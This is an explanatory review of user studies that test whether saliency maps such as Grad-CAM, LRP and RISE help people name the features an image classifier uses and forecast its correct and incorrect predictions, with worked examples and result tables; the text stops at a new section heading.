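# Do saliency explanations help people judge which image features affect a model's accuracy?

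## What saliency maps show and how their usefulness is tested

A saliency map is a picture, laid over an image or shown beside it, that marks the regions that most influenced a model's output. Modern image classifiers, the programs that put labels such as "cat" or "train" on photographs, are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell directly from those numbers why a model chose a label. Researchers devised saliency maps in the hope that seeing which parts of a photograph mattered would help people learn how the model works and when to distrust it. Experiments have given mixed results. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies and found benefits in some, no effect in others and harm in others.

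A saliency map highlights regions of an image, but viewers must infer from them when the model will fail, and that inference can be wrong. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) shows a map that highlights the rails in a photograph correctly labelled "train", next to a map for a photograph without a train, where the highlighted region only resembles rails. A viewer might conclude that the model will miss a train whose rails are covered by snow, or report a train on an empty track. Both predictions could be wrong, since the carriages may be enough on their own. This matters in practice because some models do rely on such features. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes a real classifier that recognised trains by rails and boats by water, and warns that such a model will fail on a sailing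 boat on a trailer.

### How a map is made

Every saliency method assigns a number to each pixel or patch of the image, and software displays the numbers as colours, usually with red for the highest. The methods differ in how they calculate the numbers.

Grad-CAM, the method used most often in experiments with people, relies on gradients, which measure how much an output would change if some quantity changed slightly. In a convolutional network, the usual kind of image classifier, the late layers hold "feature maps", small grids that each register where in the image some pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the gradient of the score for one class, such as "train", with respect to every cell of every feature map in the last of these layers. Each feature map's weight is the average gradient over its cells. Grad-CAM then multiplies each feature map by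 its weight, adds the results cell by cell, and sets negative totals to zero, so that only evidence for the class remains. With A for a feature map and α for its weight, each cell's value is max(0, Σ αA). In the networks the paper describes, the resulting grid is 14 by 14 cells, and stretching it to the size of the photograph makes Grad-CAM maps look like soft blobs.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output score itself among the input pixels, working backwards through the network. In the basic rule, each unit divides the relevance it has received among the units that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed, and the shares in every layer add up to the original score. If a unit holds 6 points of relevance and its two inputs contributed +4 and −1, the inputs get 8 and −2. Pixels can therefore count for a label or against it. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear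 Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) defines LRP as a set of constraints. Several ways of dividing the score satisfy them, so one decision can have more than one legitimate map.

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) needs no access to the model's internals. It covers random parts of the photograph many times and records the model's score for each masked copy. A pixel's importance is the average score over the copies in which that pixel stayed visible. If the score for "train" averages 0.7 when a patch of rail is visible and 0.4 when a patch of sky is visible, the rail appears redder on the map. In one of the paper's examples, a network had reported a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep.

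Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question in ordinary language about an image, and many models built for it already compute something like a saliency map. *Stacked Attention Networks for Image Question Answering* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2015) presents a network that divides the image into 196 regions and uses the question to compute a weight for each, with the weights summing to one. The answering stage receives a mixture of the regions in those proportions, usually after a second round of weighting. For a question about what is sitting in the basket on a bicycle, the first round put weight on the bicycle, basket and dogs, and the second narrowed to the dogs. A saliency map made from such weights is called an attention map.

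The model uses these weights in computing its answer, whereas the other methods estimate importance afterwards. But the weights belong to only one step of the computation. In this network the answering stage also receives the question, so an answer may depend almost entirely on the wording even when the map highlights a sensible region. The model used in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018), for example, in many cases answered from the first few words of the question.

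### What a map leaves out

A saliency map shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but not what the model picked up there. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this limit with an animal's ear. If the map highlights the ear, the viewer still does not know whether the model responds to a pointed ear, a narrow one or one with a broad base. Similarly, if the map highlights rails, the model may be responding to parallel lines, a metallic shine or the gravel in between, and each would lead to different mistakes. The same limit motivates *SketchXplain* (2026), which proposes line drawings in place of maps.

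Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that a viewer also cannot tell from a saliency map whether the score would fall by 0.1 or by 0.6 if a feature were absent, or whether two features together have more effect than each alone. A map cannot highlight something that is not in the picture. When the model overlooks a train, the map for "train" tends to be nearly blank, and the viewer has to guess what was missing. Colour, contrast and lighting are properties of the whole image, so a map cannot mark them in a particular region, and Alqaraawi and colleagues suspect that highlighted regions may draw people's attention away from them.

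Saliency maps can suggest that a model relies on a feature, but testing this requires changing the feature. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined a classifier that did very well on test photographs of horses. Its saliency maps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. The researchers confirmed that the tag affected the classifier by editing images. Removing the tag markedly weakened the evidence for "horse", and pasting it onto a picture of a car changed the label from "car" to "horse".

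All this assumes that the map is faithful to the model, and some maps are not. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some methods produce maps that depend on neither the model nor its training data. They compare these methods to edge detection, which traces the outlines in a photograph without a model. Such a map can look convincing because people expect the important features to be at the outlines. In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) used artificial data built from logical rules, so they knew which inputs a correct decision requires. Every method they analysed missed some of the required information in some scenarios.

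A faithful map can still mislead a viewer who takes it to answer a different question. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "Why husky?", which asks what supports the label, from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?", which asks what separates the two breeds, and from the broader "Why dog?". Fur texture may be a good explanation of why the label is "husky" rather than "shih-tzu", but it doesn't explain why the label is "husky" rather than "cat". Similarly, rails explain why a photograph is labelled "train" rather than "bus", but do little to explain why it isn't labelled "tram". Grad-CAM and most of the older methods address "Why husky?", but the map doesn't indicate this, so a viewer who wants to know why the label is "train" rather than "tram" will read the map as answering that question.

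### What experimenters ask people to do

An experimenter can ask a viewer to name the features the model uses, to predict the model's output for a new image, or to predict whether that output will be right. A viewer who can name the features may still be unable to make either prediction. For example, suppose two classifiers output "train" whenever an image scores at least 50 points. Classifier A gives 60 points for rails and 30 for carriages, while classifier B gives 70 for rails and 55 for carriages. For an ordinary photograph of a train, both saliency maps show bright rails and dimmer carriages, so a viewer can correctly name rails as the most important feature for either classifier. If snow hides the rails, classifier A gives the image 30 points and misses the train, while classifier B gives it 55 and detects the train. Knowing that rails matter most is not enough to predict either result.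 With real images, viewers must also recognise the same feature at another angle or scale, a difficulty that Alqaraawi and colleagues stress.

When there are two labels and the truth is obvious, predicting a model's output is equivalent to predicting whether it is correct. Someone who expects the model to answer "train" for an empty track expects an error. The two tasks differ when many answers are possible. The VQA model that Chandrasekaran and colleagues used could choose among 1,000 answers, and a person may well foresee that it will miscount a crowd without foreseeing the number it gives. The tasks also differ when the viewer does not know the truth. Colin and colleagues had laypeople predict which of two plant families a model would assign to a leaf, which a person can learn to do without knowing whether the model is right.

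Studies also differ in when they show the maps. Colin and colleagues show them while people study examples but not during the test, because a map of the test image might reveal the answer. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) keeps the map on the test image. If the choice is between "barn" and "flagpole" and the map leaves the barn dim, that is a strong hint about this photograph, even to someone who has learned nothing general about the model. Both designs are reasonable, but only the first isolates what people learn from maps, because the second also counts what they can infer from the test image's map.

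### The measures, with ten invented cases

Model accuracy is the share of a set of cases that the model gets right, while correctness is whether it gets a single case right. A viewer may know that a model recognises nine trains in ten without knowing whether it is right about a particular photograph. Forecast accuracy is the share of cases in which a person correctly predicts what the model will output, or whether it will be right. Yang and colleagues call this fidelity in the barn-and-flagpole experiment. Sensitivity is forecast accuracy on the cases the model gets right, and specificity is forecast accuracy on the cases it gets wrong.

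In the table below, a model must output "train" or "no train". One viewer predicts the model's output without help. Another has studied saliency maps of earlier cases and concluded that rails affect the output.

| Photograph | Model's output | Is the model right? | Forecast without maps | Forecast with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Train on open track | train | yes | train (hit) | train (hit) |
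| 2. Train on a bridge | train | yes | train (hit) | train (hit) |
| 3. Goods train in a yard | train | yes | train (hit) | train (hit) |
| 4. Car on a motorway | no train | yes | no train (hit) | no train (hit) |
| 5. Cow in a meadow | no train | yes | no train (hit) | no train (hit) |
| 6. Train at a platform, rails partly hidden | train | yes | train (hit) | no train (miss) |
| 7. Empty track | train | no | no train (miss) | train (hit) |
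| 8. Train at night, barely visible | no train | no | no train (hit) | no train (hit) |
| 9. Train, rails under snow | no train | no | train (miss) | no train (hit) |
| 10. Ladder lying on gravel | train | no | no train (miss) | no train (miss) |

The model is right on six photographs of ten, so its accuracy on this set is 60%. The viewer without maps forecasts all six of those and one of the four errors, which makes a sensitivity of 100%, a specificity of 25% and a forecast accuracy of 70%. The viewer with maps loses the train at the platform and gains the empty track and the snow. Sensitivity falls to 83%, specificity rises to 75%, and forecast accuracy comes to 80%. The three figures hang together by a simple rule:

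forecast accuracy = model accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − model accuracy) × specificity

For the viewer with maps this is 0.6 × 0.83 + 0.4 × 0.75, or 0.80.

Forecast accuracy thus depends on both the person and the mix of cases, which the experimenter chooses. In the same barn-and-flagpole experiment, Yang and colleagues showed participants two model errors for every correct classification. They describe an imaginary participant who knows every true label and assumes that the model will agree, a pure case of belief projection (expecting the model to see and decide as one does oneself). This participant would have a sensitivity of 100%, a specificity of 0% and a forecast accuracy of 33%. If the model were right in 90% of cases, the same participant would have a forecast accuracy of 90% without understanding the model at all.

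### Baselines and ratings

A high score may therefore have nothing to do with the explanation, so an experiment needs a baseline group that does the same task without one. Comparing scores with the 50% expected from random guessing is too easy a test. In the VQA experiment of Chandrasekaran and colleagues, always guessing that the model would answer correctly would have scored 58.29%, and people with neither explanations nor practice scored 62.66%. A group that saw maps and scored 62% would be well above 50% even though the maps hadn't helped.

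The baseline group should ideally be different people, since those who do a task first without maps and then with them have already practised. Colin and colleagues keep the groups separate and divide the forecast accuracy of the group with explanations by that of the group without. For the invented viewers above, this gives 80/70, or 1.14. They also add a group that sees a map computed from the photograph alone, without using the model. If any coloured overlay makes people pay closer attention, this group should improve too. It scored slightly below the baseline in two of three tasks and slightly above it in the other, so closer attention is a poor explanation for the larger gains that real maps brought in some tasks.

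Automatic tests cannot replace tests with people. The deletion test of Petsiuk and colleagues blanks out pixels, starting with those the saliency map marks as most important, and records how fast the model's score falls. This checks whether the map is true to the model, but not whether people can use it. Colin and colleagues found that the methods that did best on such a test were no more useful to people than other methods, and if anything were less useful.

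Ratings of saliency maps are easy to collect and still common. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, report that 65 participants perceived the maps from their training method as more sufficient and trustworthy. This doesn't establish whether the participants could use the maps to predict the model's behavior. Higher trust is also not necessarily an improvement, because a useful map should lower trust in the cases a model gets wrong. Müller notes that maps have often raised self-reported trust without improving performance. People's confidence in their own judgments can be unreliable too. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) reports an experiment in which 50 people used saliency maps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to a model. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they were "very confident"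 about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

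## Experiments that ask people to name the features a classifier uses

To test whether saliency maps teach people which features matter to a classifier, experimenters can ask them to name some. Of the 68 user studies that Müller reviewed, only three asked people to identify the areas of an image that were relevant to a model, while many more asked them to predict its output. The experiment by Alqaraawi and colleagues is the most informative of the three because the same people named features and predicted the model's output, so readers can check whether the two abilities are related.

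### The cat and horse experiment

Alqaraawi and colleagues recruited 64 people with a technical background and gave each the same 14 photographs, seven for the label "cat" and seven for the label "horse". For every photograph, participants listed two or three features they thought the classifier was sensitive to and two or three they thought it ignored. They then predicted whether the classifier would recognise a cat (or a horse) in the photograph, and rated their confidence. They were paid £8, plus 50 pence for each correct prediction.

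The classifier was VGG16, a convolutional network that the researchers had adapted to PASCAL VOC, a public collection of photographs labeled with 20 kinds of object. They deliberately didn't train it to its best possible performance, to see whether participants could learn its limitations as well as its strengths.

Participants saw 12 similar examples from the training set above each test photograph, along with the network's result for each example. The network had found the animal in six, missed it in three, and reported an animal that wasn't there in three. Half the participants also saw an LRP map next to each example. Independently of this, half saw a bar chart of the network's ten highest scores for each example, which made four groups: maps only, scores only, both and neither. Nobody saw a map of the test photograph itself, so the maps could help only if people learned something from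 the examples that also applied to the test photograph.

Two of the researchers sorted the features that participants named into two groups. "Saliency features" are on or near the animal, where a map could highlight them, and include ears, legs, fur, outline, and equipment such as a saddle or a leash. "General attributes" include colour, contrast, blur and background. The researchers excluded two people who had misunderstood the question, and dropped all the answers about ignored features because many participants had misread that part.

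Saliency features made up 83.9% of the features named by people who saw saliency maps and 54.6% of those named by people who didn't. The bar charts had no comparable effect. For horses, people who saw the maps mentioned legs, tail, belly and outline much more often, and background and colour less often.

### How much the forecasts improved

The maps had a much smaller effect on forecasts. People with maps predicted the network's output correctly in 60.7% of cases, against 55.1% for people without (p = 0.045, meaning that if maps had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 22 such experiments). On 14 photographs, that gain of 5.6 percentage points is about 0.8 of a photograph per person, while individuals typically differed from their group's average by about one and a half photographs. The bar charts made no significant difference to forecasts either.

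Both scores are also low given the mix of photographs. For each animal, Alqaraawi and colleagues chose three photographs in which the network had found it, two in which it had missed it and two in which it had reported one that wasn't there. The network was right in 6 cases of 14, or 42.9%, so always predicting that it would be wrong would have scored 57.1%. That is better than the group without maps and only half a photograph worse than the group with them. Always answering "yes, it will recognise the animal" would have scored 71.4%, because the network's output was "cat" or "horse" in 10 cases of 14. The set had no photograph in which it correctly reported no animal. Participants didn't know the mix and had no reason to adopt either strategy, but the 60.7% scored by the group with maps is little evidence that they understood the network.

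Participants overestimated the network, predicting that it would succeed in 67.3% of cases. This is consistent with their projecting their own ability to spot a cat onto the network. The table shows the results for each kind of case. The figures for all participants come from the paper's results section, while 43.8% and 49.2% come from its conclusion and apparently apply to the groups with maps. The whole-number percentages are calculated from the other figures, assuming the groups with and without maps were equal in size.

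| What the network did | Photographs | Correct forecasts, all participants | With maps | Without maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the animal | 6 | 79.4% | 80% | 79% |
| Reported an animal that wasn't there | 4 | 46.9% | 49.2% | 45% |
| Missed the animal | 4 | 36.7% | 43.8% | 30% |
| All cases | 14 | 58% | 60.7% | 55.1% |

On these figures, maps left sensitivity at about 80% and raised specificity from about 37% to 46.5%. Most of the gain came from photographs in which the network missed the animal. This is surprising because Alqaraawi and colleagues judged the example maps for missed animals almost useless, since they highlight so little. Perhaps people learned from the other maps which features the network needed to recognize an animal, and noticed when a test photograph lacked them. But this part of the gain comes from four photographs, and one or two unusual ones could account for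 it.

The significance test does not remove this worry, because it treats the 14 photographs as fixed. It tests whether other people would show the same gain on these photographs, not whether the gain would appear on different ones. Alqaraawi and colleagues decline to draw conclusions about the separate kinds of case, because they had not fully varied the order of the photographs and had included no correct "no animal" results. The maps did not change how confident people felt, and the typical answer was "slightly confident".

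### Repeating a highlight and knowing its effect

Saliency maps had a large effect on the features people named but a small effect on their forecasts. People may have learned which features mattered but been unable to apply that knowledge to a new photograph, or they may have learned little and repeated what they had seen. Someone who sees legs marked in red on several horses and writes "legs" has read the maps correctly. Müller finds it unsurprising that maps help with this task, since their purpose is to mark the areas that influenced the output.

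The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the researchers did not check independently which features affected the network. They counted "ears" as a saliency feature whether or not ears mattered to VGG16 and whether or not any map had highlighted them. If the network recognised horses partly by the trees behind them, a map could show this, but the researchers would have classed the correct answer "trees" as a general attribute because it names a background feature. The 83.9% therefore shows that people with maps talked more about parts of the animal and its equipment, but not that those parts affected the network.

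Someone who knows a feature's effect knows what the network will do when that feature changes, for example when tall grass hides a horse's legs. Alqaraawi and colleagues doubt that people can learn this from maps alone, partly because maps cannot highlight a missing feature or a property of the whole image, such as lighting. They add that people can easily see that a horse's tail is missing and treat that as a reason for an error, whereas a network responds to patterns that may not correspond to any named part. The people with maps also mentioned colour less often, so if colour was important to the network, the maps had made their lists worse.

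The researchers recommend combining saliency maps with information about how the network behaves across many images, such as how strongly the label "cat" depends on whether a nose is present. They also point out that little is known about which examples to show. Participants saw 12 per photograph because people in pilot studies who were given too many looked at only some of them. A different set of 12 might have led to different conclusions.

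People can also draw the wrong conclusion from the examples they see. Müller cites a study by Balayn and colleagues in which people tended to assume that the features used in correctly classified images were relevant and those used in misclassified images were irrelevant. This assumption is wrong because a classifier can use the same feature in both cases. For example, a classifier that recognises trains by their rails uses the rails both when it correctly identifies a train and when it mistakes an empty track for one.

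### Asking what happens when part of an image is hidden

A better way to test whether people know which features a model uses is to hide part of an image and ask them how the model will respond, because their answers can be checked against its actual output. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) did this in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, using VGGNet, a network of the same family, and photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. They argue that a single saliency map is a poor guide to such questions because a network may have several independent ways of recognising the same object.

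The researchers divided each photograph into 49 square patches and searched for small sets of patches that were enough on their own for the network to recognize the label. A set qualified if, with everything else blacked out, the network was at least 90% as confident in the label as it was for the whole photograph, and if no smaller set within it met that threshold. For about 80% of the photographs, ten patches or fewer were enough, about a fifth of the image. The paper reports an average of about two non-overlapping sets per photograph, but its own breakdown lists only one set for 79% of photographs, which is hard to reconcile with that average. The network can therefore sometimes reach the same label from different parts of a photograph, but this may be less common than the paper's title implies.

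The researchers display these sets in what they call a structured attention graph. The top of the graph shows up to three sets of patches that are each sufficient. Each set has copies below it with one more patch removed, along with the network's confidence in each copy. This could help with the two imaginary train classifiers from the previous section. Their saliency maps looked alike, with bright rails and dimmer carriages, but only one classifier could recognise a train from the carriages alone. A graph of which parts are enough for the label "train" would show that difference.

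In the main experiment, 60 engineering students each answered ten questions. Each question showed a photograph and two copies with different parts blacked out. Participants had to predict which copy the network would more confidently assign the original label. They answered first without an explanation and then again with a structured attention graph, a Grad-CAM map or an I-GOS map, depending on their group. I-GOS searches for the regions whose removal most affects the score.

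| Explanation | Average score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Structured attention graph | 8.6 |
| I-GOS map | 5.4 |
| Grad-CAM map | 5.3 |

Guessing would give an average score of 5, and scores before any explanation were close to that. People who could see which regions the map marked as important were thus barely better than chance at identifying the regions the network did not need. In both map groups, people were almost equally confident in their right and wrong answers, whereas people shown the graphs were more confident when they were right.

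These results are stronger evidence against the maps than for the graphs. A graph lists the network's confidence for many combinations of patches, and the question was about two other combinations. When participants clicked on one of the two copies, the software highlighted the parts of the graph that shared patches with it. A high score therefore shows that people can look up measured effects and combine them, but not that they had learned anything about the network that they could apply to another photograph. Another 40 students used either graphs without the clicking or the clicking with only the top row of the graph, and both groups scored significantly lower than people with the full version. Those using graphs without the clicking still scored higher than people using either kind of map.

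The finding that the maps performed poorly has two limitations. The questions used pictures with black squares on them, unlike anything the network had learned from, and Shitole and colleagues suspect that the edges of the squares lower the network's scores. The result also depends on which pairs of copies people had to compare. If both copies preserve equally red areas, a map can't help people choose between them.

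In a related approach, *LIMETREE* (Sokol and Flach, 2025) fits a small decision tree that imitates the model's behaviour around one image for several labels at once, so the same explanation covers both why the model favours one label and what would make it favour another. This partly explains why a photograph is labelled "husky" rather than "shih-tzu", which most saliency maps do not explain. Sokol and Flach tested the method in quantitative experiments and a preliminary user study. Müller counts an earlier version among the experiments in which explanations helped people identify the image areas that affected a prediction.

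### Comparing three kinds of map

Researchers might hope to identify useful maps by calculation alone, since asking people to name features may be a poor measure and hiding features is laborious. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* by evaluating the same maps with ratings, tasks and mathematical metrics. They compared Grad-CAM with Guided Backpropagation and LIME. Guided Backpropagation traces a score back to individual pixels and discards negative contributions along the way, producing something like an outline sketch of the object. LIME hides segments of the image, measures how the score changes, and displays the segments that mattered most.

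The analysis covered 166 people, nearly all graduates in information and communication technology. Each person saw only one kind of map. In each of 12 rounds, they studied three photographs of one kind of object, along with the map for each photograph. They then estimated what percentage of such photographs the classifier, a standard network (ResNet50), would label correctly, and predicted which of six more photographs it would get right.

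| Map | Average error in estimating the classifier's accuracy | Wrong predictions about single photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18 points | 37% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 20 points | 39% |
| LIME | 21 points | 40% |

Grad-CAM did best on both tasks, although its lead over Guided Backpropagation in the second was not statistically significant. The researchers had expected Guided Backpropagation to do best, on the theory that human vision favours edges over surfaces. Each person made 72 predictions about single photographs, and the best group averaged only about two more correct predictions than the worst. Part of Grad-CAM's lead may also come from how the maps were displayed. The Grad-CAM maps lay over a clearly visible photograph and the LIME maps over a faint one, while the Guided Backpropagation maps had no photograph behind them. Participants could always see the original photograph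 above the map, but matching the two takes effort.

The experiment also doesn't show that any of the maps helped, because it had no group without maps. Kares and colleagues describe the error rates as only slightly better than chance, but even that may overstate how well participants did. If the classifier was right about three photographs in four, someone who always predicted that it would be right would have been wrong 25% of the time, less often than any of the three groups.

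The mathematical metrics gave a different ranking. Guided Backpropagation scored best on four of the seven, Grad-CAM on two and LIME on one. The metrics disagree partly because they measure different properties: how faithful a map is to the model, how concise it is, how much it changes when the image changes slightly, and how much of the highlighting falls inside a hand-drawn box around the object. For example, a faithful map for the horse classifier that relied on a source tag in the corner would score badly on the box measure, because it would highlight the tag instead of the horse.

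Two metrics that are both supposed to measure faithfulness also disagreed. Guided Backpropagation scored better on the deletion test, which blacks out the most important pixels first. Grad-CAM scored better on the insertion test, which starts with a blurred photograph and restores the most important pixels first. The shape of the maps is a likely reason. Blacking out pixels along the outlines quickly makes an object unrecognisable, but restoring scattered outline pixels may give the network less useful information than restoring a whole ear at once, as a Grad-CAM blob does.

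Some metrics did track how well people estimated the classifier's accuracy. Better deletion scores went with better estimates in two of the three groups, and so did better scores on the box measure. For other metrics, better scores went with worse estimates, as with insertion scores among people who saw LIME maps. None of these associations is strong evidence, because the metrics varied only across 12 kinds of object, and one easy kind could create or hide a pattern. But they don't support the idea that a metric could replace tests with people.

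Kares and colleagues also had participants name features, as in the cat and horse experiment, but left the counts out of their main results. They explain that relevant features are hard to tell from irrelevant ones and that naming more features doesn't necessarily mean understanding more. Their own data support the second point, since people with Guided Backpropagation maps named more features than people with LIME maps but were not significantly better at either task.

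### Naming and forecasting when the rule is known

To check whether people name the right feature, researchers need to know which feature the classifier uses, so some have planted one in a set of images. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used wavy curves instead of images, because people can often guess from their own knowledge what matters in a photograph. Its 200 participants predicted whether a simulated AI would label each curve "A" or "B". Every curve contained one decisive stretch, and the label was "A" if that stretch was a peak and "B" if it was a valley. The rest of the curve had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed the coloured heatmap laid over the curve to know which one determined the label. The heatmap showed where the decisive stretch was, but people had to work out for themselves that the label depended on its shape.

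Participants practised on 20 curves, learning the AI's answer after each, and then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback. They saw the heatmap throughout. For some groups, the researchers shifted it sideways so that it covered only part of the decisive stretch of the curve. At the end, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Share of the heatmap on the decisive stretch | Participants | Average forecast accuracy | Named the right pattern |
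|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Even with a perfectly accurate heatmap and a rule that fits in one sentence, only about a quarter of people could state the rule. The average forecasting score was 69.0%, compared with 50% for guessing, but some people forecast very well and others barely better than chance. With the heatmap shifted to 70% or less, nobody scored above 75%. It is unclear from the results whether the smaller shift, to 85%, did any harm.

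People's ability to name the right pattern often didn't match their ability to forecast the model. Of the 23 people with the accurate heatmap who forecast at least 16 of the 20 test curves correctly, only 12 named the right pattern, while nine named a wrong one and two named none. In the group with 85% overlap, 17 people named the right pattern, but nine of them got fewer than 16 forecasts right. Measurement may explain some of this mismatch, because the shape of a curve is hard to put into words and a participant who only mentioned "peaks" could get credit for the full rule. Even so, the features someone lists are an unreliable guide to whether they can predict a model, and the reverse is also true.

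Another 23 people, spread over all four groups, described only the heatmap, saying for example that the AI focused on the "hot areas". They were repeating what the heatmap showed, which is easy to recognise here because a stretch of curve has no everyday name. In a photograph, the hot area might be a leg or an ear, so someone who only reads off the highlight would write "legs", the same answer as someone who knows how legs affect the score. People in the curve experiment also judged their own understanding poorly. With the heatmap shifted to 70% or 55%, about four in ten agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although their groups' forecasts were close to chance.

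Every group in this experiment saw a heatmap, so Baer and colleagues can't tell whether the shifted heatmaps misled people or just failed to inform them. The photograph experiments of Colin and colleagues are relevant here because one group saw maps computed without the model. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis that revisits this design, concludes that these uninformative maps made people worse at predicting what the classifier would do and that a wrong explanation is worse than none. These conclusions are stronger than the published scores support, since this group scored close to the baseline in all three tasks.

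## Experiments that compare correct with incorrect predictions

Saliency maps could help people anticipate a model's errors but mislead them about its correct predictions, and a single forecasting score would hide both effects. Some researchers therefore report results separately for correct and incorrect predictions. Yang and colleagues report the most detailed results, and their barn-and-flagpole experiment also tests whether belief projection explains why people forecast models badly.

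### Forecasting which of two labels a model chose

The analysis covers 631 people recruited online, who each looked at 150 photographs. The instructions described a robot that classifies images and sometimes makes mistakes. For each photograph, participants guessed which of two labels the robot had chosen, and they never learned whether they had guessed correctly. The robot was a version of ResNet-50 that had labelled 50 of the photographs correctly and 100 incorrectly.

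One of the two options was always the true label. The other was the model's prediction when the model was wrong, or a category that the model easily confuses with the true one when it was right. Each forecast was therefore about whether the model had chosen the true label.

The researchers tested 15 combinations of labels, examples and maps. The labels were either real names, such as "barn" and "flagpole", or "Category A" and "Category B". Some groups saw two example photographs of each category, and others saw none. Some saw saliency maps, either as a coloured overlay or as a blur over the unimportant parts of the image. The overlay and the blur had similar effects, so the researchers pooled their results.

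The table compares three imaginary participants with two real groups. One group of 76 people saw only the photograph and the labels, and the other group of 66 also saw saliency maps and helpful examples.

| Participant | Sensitivity | Specificity | Forecast accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Understands the model perfectly | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Knows every true label and expects the model to agree | 100% | 0% | 33% |
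| Real people, no explanation | 85.26% | 32.54% | 49.83% |
| Real people, maps and helpful examples | 78.90% | 43.98% | 55.04% |

Participants who saw no explanations came closest to the imaginary participant who expects the model to agree with them. They forecast the true label for 85% of the photographs the model got right and 67% of those it got wrong. Pure belief projection would have made both figures 100%. Part of the shortfall may be because participants were unsure what some photographs showed, since someone who can't tell a silky terrier from a Yorkshire terrier has no firm belief to project. Yang and colleagues assumed that people usually knew the true label and didn't ask participants what they saw in each photograph.

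With the full explanation, a typical person correctly forecast about 11 more of the 100 errors and about three fewer of the 50 correct predictions, a net gain of about eight photographs in 150. Both groups still did worse than someone who always predicted an error, which would have scored 67%. Participants could not have known that errors were so common, but the comparison shows that they were still far from understanding the model.

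### How Bayesian Teaching chooses examples and maps

The group with the full explanation saw both the maps and the examples, so this result doesn't show which of them helped. Yang and colleagues produced both with a method they call Bayesian Teaching, which selects the examples most likely to lead a learner to a particular conclusion. In this study, that conclusion is the label the model gave, whether or not it is correct. Testing thousands of sets of examples on people would be impractical, so the researchers used a computer model as the learner. This was also ResNet-50, adapted to classify a photograph based on four examples.

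Suppose the model labels a photograph of a barn "flagpole". The stand-in scores how well the photograph fits a pair of example flagpoles and a pair of example barns. Its probability of answering "flagpole" is the flagpole score divided by the sum of the two scores. With invented scores of 0.09 for the flagpoles and 0.01 for the barns, that is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.01), or 90%. The researchers counted a set of examples as helpful if this probability was above 80%. Other groups saw "random" sets, for which this probability could be anything from 0 to 100%.

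To make the maps, the method treats pixels as the examples. It averages 1,000 random masks, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to its label when that mask is applied to the photograph. RISE, an established saliency method, uses the same calculation but draws the masks differently, so the findings about these maps are also about that method.

Compared with random examples, helpful examples improved people's forecasts when the model was right but made no significant difference when it was wrong. Likewise, the stand-in's probabilities predicted how well people would do on the correct cases but not on the errors. Four photographs are unlikely to convince a person that a barn is a flagpole, even if they might lead a network to label it as one. The examples therefore probably don't explain why people who saw the full explanation anticipated more errors.

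### The effect of the maps alone

Yang and colleagues report a regression on all 631 participants that separates the effect of maps from the effects of examples, labels and the difficulty of the photographs. Maps improved forecasts when the model was wrong (a coefficient of +0.43) and worsened them when it was right (−0.56). The coefficients are changes in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of a correct forecast. The paper gives no percentages for people who saw maps without examples, but applying the coefficients to the group without explanations would raise specificity from about 33% to 43% and lower sensitivity from about 85% to 77%. This rough conversion, which is not in the paper, suggests that maps account for nearly all of the improvement in forecasting the model's errors.

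The coefficients also cast doubt on how much people learned from the maps. Someone who had learned to spot the model's errors would forecast the true label less often when the model was wrong, but not when it was right. With maps, the odds that people forecast the true label were about 35% lower when the model was wrong and about 43% lower when it was right. This pattern would occur if maps made people doubt the model more on every photograph. General doubt was enough to raise the overall score here because the model was wrong on two in three photographs, but it would lower the score for a model that is usually right.

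Yang and colleagues interpret the maps more favourably. They suggest that a map shows when the model is attending to something senseless or ambiguous. In the image of the dim barn, for example, the model attended more to the weathervane. In another, it attended to thin metal strips, which both an electric fan and a buckle can have.

Their main evidence is the effect of familiarity. Seven other people had said, for each pair of categories, whether they could match the photographs to the labels. Participants forecast the model's correct predictions better for familiar pairs, but its errors worse. This fits belief projection well, because people should expect the model to succeed where they find the task easy. Maps weakened both tendencies. They would not have done so if they had only made people doubt every prediction by the same amount, so people seemed to be using what the maps showed. A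 viewer has to know what a barn looks like to notice that a map doesn't highlight it. But the maps also made people doubt correct predictions about familiar things, so people didn't always read them correctly.

### Photographs that fool a classifier

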